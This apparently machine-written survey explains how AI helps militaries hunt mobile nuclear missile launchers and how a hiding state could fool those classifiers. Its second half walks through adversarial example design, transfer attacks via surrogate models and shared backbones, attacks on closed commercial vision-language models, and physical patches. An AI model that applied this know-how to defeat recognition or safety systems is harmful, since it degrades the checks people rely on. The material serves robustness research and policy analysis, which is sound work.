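# Adversarial Attacks on AI Missile Tracking and Nuclear Counterforce

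## Nuclear counterforce and the search for mobile missiles

Nuclear counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. The attacker has to know where the weapons are, so several nuclear-armed states keep part of their arsenal on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Militaries have turned to AI to find these vehicles because the search involves more satellite, drone and radio data than human analysts can get through. The side with the launchers can now try to make the AI misread what the sensors record, as well as hide the vehicles from the sensors.

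The North Korean missile base at Sino-ri is 212 kilometers north of the demilitarized zone. *Undeclared North Korea*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a regiment-sized unit there with Nodong-1 medium-range missiles. The base is one of about 20 missile bases that North Korea has not declared. Its location is known, but if a launcher left it at night during a crisis, an hour later the launcher could be on any of several roads, in a tunnel or in a shed. To destroy it, a state would have to find it again, distinguish it from other heavy trucks, and track it until a weapon arrived.

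North Korea would behave roughly this way, according to *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), a study for the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. In peacetime the warheads probably sit in underground storage, perhaps in pieces so that the leader keeps control of them. In a crisis the launchers disperse. *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (38 North, 2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. These missiles are dual-capable, meaning they can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the outside of the truck may not show which.

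### What a disarming strike requires

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the opponent no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Damage limitation has the lesser aim of destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the retaliation. Suppose a state has 50 nuclear-armed launchers and an attack destroys 45 of them. The attack has succeeded at damage limitation, because five missiles kill far fewer people than 50, but it has failed disastrously as a disarming strike, because the attacker has started a nuclear war with a state that can still destroy five cities.

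Loss argues that an attacker trying to disarm an enemy must be certain of destroying or disabling every weapon, since a single surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. Loss gives this as the reason no state has ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal. A strike meant to limit damage doesn't require that certainty. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are about to be launched anyway is comparing a strike that destroys most of them with no strike at all, and may decide that destroying most of them is good enough. A search that finds 80 percent of the launchers is therefore close to useless for disarming an enemy, but quite valuable to a leader who thinks the war has already begun.

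Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that an attacker can combine a mostly disarming strike with efforts to incapacitate whatever survives or absorb the retaliation. An attacker with good missile defenses might accept the risk of two or three surviving missiles, but only to the extent that it trusts those defenses.

A state that might be attacked cares about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Analysts have long disagreed about how much retaliation deterrence requires. First-strike stability exists when neither side's forces give it a reason to strike first. Loss takes the term from a 1989 RAND study by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, who compared how each side would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it struck second. First-strike stability depends on weapons and how states deploy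 them, while crisis stability also depends on fear and misperception.

States have protected their ability to retaliate by putting missiles in hardened silos, hiding them, and keeping many of them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that silos no longer offer much safety. A warhead from an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and they put the chance at about 90 percent by 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so the ability to retaliate now depends more on hiding. Lieber and Press think better sensors are eroding that protection too, though they grant that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

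Long and Green dispute the view, held by most analysts for decades, that mobile missiles were untargetable. They write that even during the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on signals intelligence and other means of tracking Soviet mobile missiles, and did better than outside experts believed. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given time. The 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers, however, was a well-known failure.

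### From sensor to weapon

The search for the launcher from Sino-ri has several steps, and the launcher survives if any of them fails for long enough. Sensors collect images and signals. A machine-learning model picks out objects that might be launchers and classifies them, and a tracker links the detections over time. A person reviews the result, and a commander assigns a weapon.

Optical satellites produce the most familiar images but are the easiest to defeat, because they need daylight and a fairly clear sky. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. They also checked hourly weather for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and found that optical satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the 8,760 hours in 2021. Resolution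 is no longer the main problem. The company Planet runs 21 SkySat satellites with half-meter resolution, which together pass over a given place about six times a day. Even if the passes were evenly spaced and the sky always clear, a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could travel 160 kilometers between passes.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the motion of the aircraft or satellite that carries it to build detailed images of the ground. Moving-target radar detects moving vehicles by comparing the Doppler shift of their echoes with that of echoes from the surrounding ground. When a truck parks, it disappears from moving-target radar and has to be found again in a SAR image. Aircraft and drones have carried both kinds of radar for decades, but they cannot fly over an adversary in peacetime, and air defenses threaten them in war. Satellites avoid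 both problems, but they are much farther from the ground, so they need more power or a larger antenna. They also move so fast that the extra Doppler shift from a truck's motion is a tiny fraction of the shift from their own.

Tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites used to be prohibitively expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a radar constellation for this purpose. The most capable version had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time, and raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites. Since then, the Finnish company ICEYE has launched radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5–10 million each and resolve details down to 25 centimeters. Each covers ground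 about 100 times more slowly than the satellites in the 2007 study, so the savings are smaller than the price per satellite suggests, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

Radio signals are another source of information. If a launcher or its command post transmits, several satellites can triangulate the transmitter's position. Crews know this and can stay silent or use land lines.

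Once the images are collected, the model has to decide whether each vehicle-sized object in them is a launcher. A false negative is a launcher that the model misses or labels as something else, which can leave a nuclear missile available for retaliation. A false positive is some other object, such as a timber truck, that the model labels as a launcher. This wastes an analyst's time or, if no one catches the mistake, a weapon, which may kill whoever is in the truck.

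A single detection gives a launcher's position at one moment, and the launcher will have moved since. So the tracker has to link detections into a path, matching a moving dot on one radar, a parked shape in a SAR image twenty minutes later and a brief radio signal to the same vehicle. When two similar trucks pass each other or stop in the same village, the tracker can swap them and follow the wrong one while its confidence score stays high.

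A person then checks the result against other imagery and perhaps sends a drone for a closer look. This takes time, and so does the attack. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and that of cruise missiles at hours if the target is deep inside Russia or China. Ballistic missile warheads currently cannot maneuver after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight, and the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target data after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the link. The alternative is to barrage every place the launcher could have reached. That takes several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. Weapons launched from closer range arrive sooner,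 but using them brings aircraft or drones within reach of air defenses.

"Missile tracking" can also mean following missiles in flight, which militaries do mostly to warn of an attack and to guide interceptors. Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile as it climbs, and radars can follow the warheads along predictable paths through space. Much of the news about "missile-tracking satellites" concerns this kind of tracking. This section covers the search for launchers on the ground. A parked launcher has no exhaust plume and may look like ordinary traffic, so success in tracking missiles in flight shows very little about whether anyone can find one.

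### The North Korea scenario

The best-known estimate of what modern sensors could do against mobile launchers comes from Lieber and Press, who considered a hypothetical American and allied hunt for North Korea's launchers and concluded that "concealment is under great duress". By their figures, as Loss reports them, 20 SAR satellites would observe at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads, on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones with SAR and moving-target radar watching from outside the country, plus four more flying inside it, could keep about 97 percent of the road network under persistent coverage. These figures exclude other American assets, including cyber espionage, ground sensors, and satellites and drones that work in other parts of the spectrum.

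Loss objects that the analysis assumes any launcher captured by radar is also recognized as a launcher. Lieber and Press had a decent reason to leave recognition out, since they were asking what better sensors had done to concealment, and Loss allows that the simplification helps to isolate this. But a commander needs to know what share of the launchers would be found, and the 97 percent is only the share of road covered. If a model recognized 90 percent of the launchers in front of the sensors at a given moment, the chance of both covering and recognizing a particular launcher on the road would be 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87 percent. That figure excludes launchers in tunnels and any later failure by the tracker, the reviewer or the weapon.

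More sensors do not automatically help, because each adds objects to classify. Loss expects that in a real Korean crisis the volume of data would quickly overwhelm human analysts. AI is supposed to process what the analysts cannot, so whether the sensor coverage Lieber and Press describe yields targets depends heavily on how well a model can recognize a launcher.

### Why recognition is hard before anyone interferes

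Photographs of North Korean missile launchers are much scarcer than photographs of other trucks. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, Loss and Johnson (2019) explain how this disparity, which machine-learning researchers call class imbalance, affects a model that learns from labeled examples. If the training set holds 100 images of launchers and 9,900 of other trucks, a model that always answers "truck" is 99 percent accurate but misses every launcher. Training that rewards overall accuracy therefore pushes the model toward false negatives.

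To reduce missed launchers, engineers can penalize misses more heavily than false alarms during training, or create extra launcher images by warping real ones. Loss and Johnson warn that ordinary trucks that happen to resemble these synthetic launchers will set off false alarms. Penalizing misses more heavily can have a similar effect, replacing some false negatives with false positives.

The imbalance returns when the model is deployed, because real roads carry few launchers and many trucks. In a hypothetical country with 200 launchers and 100,000 trucks of similar size, a model might detect 95 percent of the launchers and mislabel only 1 percent of the trucks, which would be a good laboratory result. One pass over the country would then yield 190 correct detections and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one in six alarms would be real, and ten launchers would be missed. Operators can set a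 stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which reduces false positives but misses more launchers, or a looser one, which finds more launchers but overwhelms analysts with false alarms.

Loss and Johnson concluded from all this, and from more general arguments about machine learning, that AI could not solve the counterforce problem for the foreseeable future. Parts of their case are now outdated. They wrote that AI was "incapable of learning rich, higher-level concepts from few reference points", but models trained on huge, general image collections can now learn a new category from a handful of examples. They also argued that sharper images would demand exponentially more memory and computing time, yet neural networks now routinely handle high-resolution images.

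Two of their points are stronger. The first is that a vehicle's function makes it a launcher, but an image records only its shape. If a launcher and a crane truck have nearly the same outline at the available resolution, no model can learn to tell them apart from that image alone, and it needs other evidence, such as where the truck came from or what travels with it. The second is that nobody can test the search under real conditions before a disarming strike, which happens only once. Nobody can run it against North Korea's dispersed wartime force beforehand and count the misses, and a model's score on peacetime images and simulations may not carry over to a force that has changed its vehicles or habits. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other, so the training images go out of date.

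A few weeks later, Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, objected in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) that they had judged the model as if it worked alone. Analysts can check a detection against other imagery, and they can narrow the search with help from spies, knowledge of the enemy's doctrine, or a sighting of a submarine or launcher leaving its base. Kallenborn also argues that an attacker needs to know where every target is only once, so the model doesn't have to be right every day.

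This is a fair correction, though it helps more with false detections than with missed launchers. A reviewer who checks the model's detections can discard timber trucks mistaken for launchers, but won't see a launcher the model missed unless another source points to its location. Watching the garrison gate does help with missed launchers, because it shows how many are out and roughly where each started. But the area to search grows with every minute after that, and Kallenborn accepts that human checking takes time. He also thinks that AI is unlikely to threaten second-strike forces day to day. Much of the disagreement is about whether the attacker needs confidence in finding every launcher at a time it chooses or would settle for a lucky moment, which it would still have to recognize to carry out a disarming strike.

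### What is public and what is secret

In June 2018 Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon program that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. Loss cites the report and a remark by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, that AI lets you "find the needle in the haystack". This is the most direct public evidence that the United States has worked on the problem, but it doesn't show how well the program worked.

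Project Maven is the better documented effort. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 to analyze drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State and later extended it to other sensors and uses. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software that now carries the name, combines many data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its use grew sharply with Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports from a September conference that about 50,000 people used the system in January and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the same conference that it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

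It is hard to tell how much of this was a search for mobile launchers. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. DefenseScoop reported that the targets of the first ten days included ballistic missile sites, but such sites can be fixed buildings whose locations planners already know. The head of US Central Command said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but did not name the tools. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* adds that military users went through 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a day. That figure measures how much planners used language models and has little bearing on whether an image classifier can tell a launcher from a truck.

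The results in Iran are in dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in remarks that Joint Base San Antonio published in April, declared Iran's missile program "functionally destroyed". *“Mosaic” Challenge*, Eastwood's commentary on the campaign, credits American and Israeli forces with suppressing 95 percent of launches after some 15,000 strikes, yet estimates that Iran kept about 500 ballistic missiles in hardened mountain sites and describes its mobile launchers as a continuing threat. The 95 percent figure deserves caution because it comes from a commentary, not an intelligence assessment. If it is roughly right, it fits the distinction between the two aims of counterforce. Cutting launches by 95 percent is an excellent result against conventional missiles, but the remaining 5 percent would have been a catastrophe if Iran had been nuclear-armed. The drop in launches also does not show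 how many launchers the search found, since crews also stop firing when they stay under cover.

Public information about radar satellites that track moving vehicles is mostly about components. Canada's RADARSAT-2 showed that a satellite can detect passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 kilometers an hour. The US Congress, worried about cost, cancelled an early Pentagon program for near-continuous radar coverage. Writing at the end of 2024, Fetter and Sankaran describe a new American military architecture built from large numbers of small satellites, and a Chinese space surveillance and targeting effort with more than 400 satellites launched in two years. A launch count does not show how many satellites can track a truck, or the slowest speed at which they can track it.

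The details that would settle the argument are probably secret. Kallenborn expects states to classify what their sensors can do, where they deploy them and what data they have gathered, because a rival that knew would change its behavior. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the Pentagon is as short of launcher images as it appears. Secrecy also limits how the Pentagon can train models. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot use computing power from commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and that secure computing is among its biggest constraints. North Korea has good reason to assume that someone is using a model to search for its trucks, but it does not know which sensors feed the model, which images trained it or how often it is wrong.

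## How an attack can succeed without access to the target model

A state that knows little about the model searching for its launchers can still try to fool it, because an altered image that fools one model often fools others. The attacker is the state hiding its launchers (the hiding side), and the target model belongs to the state looking for them (the searching side).

### Small changes that add up

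An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers usually require the alteration to be small, because covering the whole picture would defeat any image classifier. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, state the attacker's task as a maximization. For an image x with correct label y and a model f, the loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker looks for an altered image x′, within a distance ε of x, that makes L(f(x′), y) as large as possible.

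In most experiments, no pixel may change by more than ε. Wang and colleagues set ε to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 6 percent of the range, which a person could easily overlook. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The hiding side usually needs only an untargeted attack, since "timber truck" and "shed" would serve it equally well.

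A toy classifier shows how the attacker chooses the change. Suppose it reads the brightness of three pixels, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and computes the score 2a − b + 3c − 1.5. A positive score means "launcher" and a negative one means "truck". An image with a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4 scores 0.1, so the classifier labels it "launcher". Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05. Darkening a and c and brightening b all lower the score, so the attacker sets a = 0.45, b = 0.65 and c = 0.35. The score drops by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, to −0.2, and the label changes to "truck".

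The more pixels a classifier uses, the weaker the changes an attacker needs for the same effect. If a classifier uses 10,000 pixels and each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.04 in the right direction shifts the score by 4. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only about 0.04, a hundredth as much, because most of it cancels out. A classifier that copes well with sensor noise can therefore still fail against a computed pattern.

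Over a small enough range, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient of the loss L in place of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the loss, and how steeply. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in that direction, giving x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L). Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

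An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient exactly. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target, including its weights. An attacker without access to the model's internals has to make a black-box attack, either by querying the target or by developing the attack on a substitute model.

### Querying the target or practicing on a substitute

An attacker who can submit images to the target model can use its answers to find changes that help fool it. When the model returns a confidence score, the attacker alters the image slightly, checks whether the score for "launcher" fell, and keeps the alterations that helped. When the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually toward the original, backing up whenever the model gets the label right. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*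 (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of queries at 1,000 to 100,000 for each adversarial example. The model's owner can make that impractical by limiting how many queries anyone may submit.

A transfer attack works without seeing any of the target's outputs. The attacker builds or borrows a surrogate model that does the same task, designs a white-box attack on it, and uses the altered image against the real target. The attack transfers to the extent that the two models' gradients point in the same direction. In the toy example, the surrogate has weights of 2, −1 and 3. If the target's weights are 1, −2 and 2, their signs match the surrogate's, so the altered image also lowers the target's score, by 0.25. If the target's weights are −2, −1 and 1, the same image does not change its score.

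Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, model a transfer attack as a game in which the defender picks a model and the attacker picks a surrogate, and neither sees the other's choice. They consider transfer the most realistic of these threats because owners can hinder other attacks by keeping weights secret and limiting queries, but a transfer attacker doesn't interact with the target until it delivers the altered image.

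### Why attacks transfer

A change to an image that fools one network can also fool another with a different design and very different weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this shared weakness to the training data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people cannot see and that a small change can reverse. They call these faint patterns non-robust features. Two networks trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same ones, so a change that reverses them fools both.

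The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment with CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each photograph slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting photographs simply look mislabeled. The researchers trained new networks on them and tested those networks on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new networks should have done no better than guessing, which gets 10 percent right. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the networks got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training.

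Some of that accuracy could have come from features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which every class had one fixed wrong label, so the visible features always pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. They then trained five network designs on the mislabeled pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by attacks on the original network, as their explanation predicts.

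Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues offered a geometric account in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). A classifier divides possible images into regions, one for each label, and an adversarial example is an image pushed across the boundary between two regions. They used handwritten digits to measure how far apart the boundaries of different models are. An average digit was 1.64 units from the surrogate's boundary in the direction of the attack, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the surrogate's. The attack moved the digit by 5 units, far enough to cross both. When the second network had been through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63 units, still much too small to stop the attack.

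They also counted the independent directions in which an image could be changed to fool the networks. For a pair of simple networks, about 44 directions fooled the surrogate on an average digit, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Later papers often quote the 25, but an attacker has less room for error against convolutional networks, the kind people usually use on images. For a pair of those, only about 2 of the 15 directions that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target.

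The two accounts are compatible, since networks that rely on the same features would tend to have similar boundaries. Neither implies that attacks always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. A model can therefore be vulnerable to a direct attack and still resist one designed on a surrogate.

The hiding side's surrogate doesn't need to resemble the target internally, as long as both respond to images in similar ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give identical answers to every image but encode their intermediate results differently, as if one used rotated coordinates. An altered image harms both equally, but an attack that directly alters the intermediate results of one network mostly fails on the other. With a random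 rotation and 1,000 dimensions, such an attack keeps only about 2.5 percent of its strength on average, and half the time it pushes in the wrong direction.

### What the attacker needs to know

White-box and black-box attacks are two ends of a range, and real attackers often fall between them, with some knowledge of the target. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, tests how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. Its scenario is a conflict in which the US military uses AI to look for a valuable enemy asset and the enemy tries to hide it.

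The test used a simple convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 until it classified 73 percent of the pictures correctly. The network was then attacked with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. In every case except the white-box one, the attacker had to train a surrogate model.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
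|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture, but not the weights | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

The black-box attacker collected its own training data and guessed the architecture wrong, yet it did only ten points worse than an attacker with full knowledge of the target. It left the target performing not much better than chance. The one-point difference between knowing the data and knowing the architecture is too small to show which matters more.

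Zhang and colleagues also repeated the black-box attack after heavily blurring the surrogate's training pictures, to imitate an attacker whose sensors have a different resolution. The target model's accuracy under attack was 20 percent, compared with 18 percent without the blurring. This matters for launchers because the hiding side can photograph its own vehicles from every angle and in every kind of weather, and probably has far more pictures of them than the searching side does. It lacks pictures from the searching side's sensors, but in this small test that kind of mismatch did little to protect the target model.

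The 55 points are not a forecast, since the experiment is several years old and used pictures only 32 pixels wide. The target was a simple network with no defenses, and it got more than a quarter of the unaltered pictures wrong. The attacker also edited the pixels directly, which the hiding side could do only by breaking into the searching side's computers. In RAND's own trials with printed patterns, the attacker did much worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses.

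### What makes transfer more or less likely

In larger tests, a badly chosen surrogate reduced an attack's success by much more. Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ordinary photographs to fool ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, then tested the same altered images on other networks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional, while ViT is a vision transformer, which processes images differently. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the alterations.

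| Attack designed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small gradient steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| The same with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Search for changes that work across a whole neighborhood (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| Random changes to both image and surrogate (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |

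The plain ten-step attack almost always fools its own surrogate, ResNet-50, but rarely fools the transformer, because it overfits to quirks that only ResNet-50 has. A cruder attack that takes a single large step fools ResNet-50 only 49.2 percent of the time, but it fools VGG-16 54.6 percent of the time, more often than the ten-step attack does. Newer methods reduce overfitting by shifting, resizing or recoloring the image during the design, or by perturbing the surrogate itself, and keeping only changes that work across these variations. In this benchmark, they lose almost no effectiveness when the target's architecture differs from the surrogate's.

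The strongest attack results depend on how much the attacker may change the image. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks in a study of 181 models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they allowed changes only a quarter as large as those in Wang and colleagues' test. At that limit, OPS reduced the accuracy of undefended models by 44 percentage points, a large drop but well short of a collapse.

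In experiments, an attack's success also depended on whether developers had hardened the target against attack. Attacks designed on ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models by 33 points on average, and that of hardened models by less than 2. When the surrogate was hardened too, hardened targets lost about 4 points. On CIFAR-10, hardening the surrogate raised the largest loss for hardened targets from under 5 points to 17. Most earlier tests used only ordinary surrogates, so they made hardened models look safer than they are.

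An attacker that doesn't know whether the target is hardened by adversarial training has a difficult choice of surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) recommends hardened surrogates for an unknown target because attacks designed on them go after general features that many networks share. But Fenaux and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates work better against ordinary targets. On CIFAR-10, attacks designed on ordinary surrogates lowered those targets' accuracy by an average of 71 points, compared with 22 for the best hardened surrogate. One attack, LGV, also worked well against ordinary targets when designed on most of the hardened surrogates, perhaps because it trains the surrogate further, which weakens the hardening. An attacker unsure of the target would probably do best to design attacks on both kinds of surrogate.

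Attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures and high accuracy, according to the summary of earlier work in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020). Using several surrogates usually helps too, though probably only if they differ. Gupta and colleagues attacked up to seven copies of one network that differed only in their random starting points, and the extra copies did not seem to improve transfer.

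An attacker's most important shortcut may be a shared backbone. Developers usually build an image model by downloading a backbone, a large network already trained on general images, and fine-tuning it for their own task. Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 families of public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between targets and surrogates. An attacker who had only the backbone's weights did about as well as one who knew everything else about how the developers built the target. One very simple attack alters the image until the backbone's internal description of it is as far as possible from the original description, without using the final task. This attack beat a strong query attack and often came close to a white-box one.

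The searching side has good reasons to start from a public backbone, since it is short of launcher images and, if it is the United States, secure computing power. Doing so could give the hiding side access to a large part of the target model. But the searching side could instead train its own backbone on classified satellite images, which would remove much of the hiding side's advantage. Outsiders don't know which option it has chosen.

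### Attacks on closed commercial models

The nearest public equivalent to a secret target is a commercial vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions about it. Outsiders can use these models but cannot see their weights or training data. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that they are harder to attack than open models because they differ more from the surrogate, and that attackers compensate by combining several surrogates with varied versions of the image.

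Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, report the strongest results so far. They tried to make the target model describe a picture of one thing as if it showed another, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. They altered 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel by no more than 16 steps out of 255, until five open image encoders all encoded each one similarly to a chosen second image. They then asked closed models to describe the altered photographs. An attack counted as successful if another AI model judged that the description matched the second image well enough.

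The attack succeeded 75.0 percent of the time on average against six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tested it on five newer models, where average success was 66.7 percent, ranging from 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some older methods did far worse on the first six models, including two that succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Part of the improvement came from varying brightness and color balance while designing the attack. Without this step, average success in a smaller test fell from 85.5 to 67.5 percent.

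These results seem to conflict with two studies from 2024, which found that image jailbreaks, pictures designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, did not transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues argue that the jailbreaks failed to transfer because an image affects the language part of such a model much like a change to its intermediate results, which differ from model to model. Jia and colleagues had an easier goal in this respect because they only needed the model to misread the picture, and the vision parts of different models may well be similar enough for that. A search for launchers also depends on the model reading pictures correctly, so the results from Jia and colleagues are more relevant here.

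These tests still differ considerably from a military search, because the attackers again edited pixels directly and the photographs showed everyday scenes. Jia and colleagues also chose some of the attack's settings by checking which worked best on the six closed models. This feedback raised the 75 percent figure, though probably not by much, since changing one of those settings moved average success only between about 79 and 86 percent. The August test on newer models better measures how the attack works on an unfamiliar target.

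### Estimating the odds against a secret model

The searching side can test its own model for this weakness, but Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that trying every possible surrogate and attack is computationally infeasible. They propose testing a sample instead. The tester shows the same images to the target and to many candidate surrogates, then compares their internal responses using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). A score of 0 means no similarity and 1 means the responses match. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. The tester picks some surrogates that score above about 0.55 and some below about 0.35, uses each one to attack the target, and fits a regression to predict how often attacks will succeed.

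Cox and Bunzel's forecasting method builds on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which compared many convolutional networks and found that success rates varied widely for some transferred attacks. They describe a procedure and suggest thresholds, but do not show that the forecasts are accurate. The choice of surrogate can also distort estimates of transferability. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the common practice of using a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate can make attacks appear to transfer better than they do.

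Computing the CKA score requires the target's internal responses, so the hiding side cannot use this method on the real target and can only test on its own models. It might train 20 different networks, design a pattern on 15 of them and try it on the other five. If the pattern fools four of the five, it probably doesn't depend on quirks of the first 15. But its chance of fooling the searching side's model isn't necessarily 80 percent, because that model may differ from all 20 in its backbone, training images and sensors.

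Even a high average success rate would be of little help in predicting whether an attack would work for a particular launcher. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific adversarial example will fool an unseen model. Someone attacking a commercial service can tolerate this uncertainty because a failed image has little consequence and the attacker can send another.

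A nuclear rival can hardly query a secret military model. It could drive an altered truck along a road when a satellite passes overhead, but the model's output would stay inside a classified network. The rival therefore has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model, with almost no feedback. This lack of feedback is a bigger handicap than not knowing whether the target is hardened. In Fenaux and colleagues' games, learning whether the target was hardened before choosing a surrogate improved the attacker's result by about one percentage point at most. Without the target's output, the rival could put the same useless pattern on every launcher it owns and not find out that it doesn't work.

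## Attacks on optical and radar imagery in the physical world

In most of the experiments so far, the attackers edited image files. To do the same, the hiding side would have to break into the searching side's network. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder who got that far could probably do more damage by other means. They consider one case more realistic, in which one organization collects the images, another analyzes them, and the intruder alters them in transit. Without that kind of access, the hiding side has to change the scene itself for the searching side's sensor to record.

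### What a printed pattern loses on the way to the model

Most physical attacks on cameras use an adversarial patch, a pattern that covers only part of the scene. Unlike the attacks described earlier, which change every pixel slightly, a patch changes only the pixels it covers, by as much as the attacker likes. The attacker can therefore print it and attach it to a vehicle or lay it on the ground.

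The attacker doesn't know exactly how the patch will look in the searching side's image. Researchers handle this with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximizing the loss L(f(x′), y) for one image, they maximize the average of L(f(T(x′)), y), where T is a random combination of rotations and changes in size and brightness. The resulting patch works across many conditions, but usually less well in any one of them than a patch designed for that condition alone.

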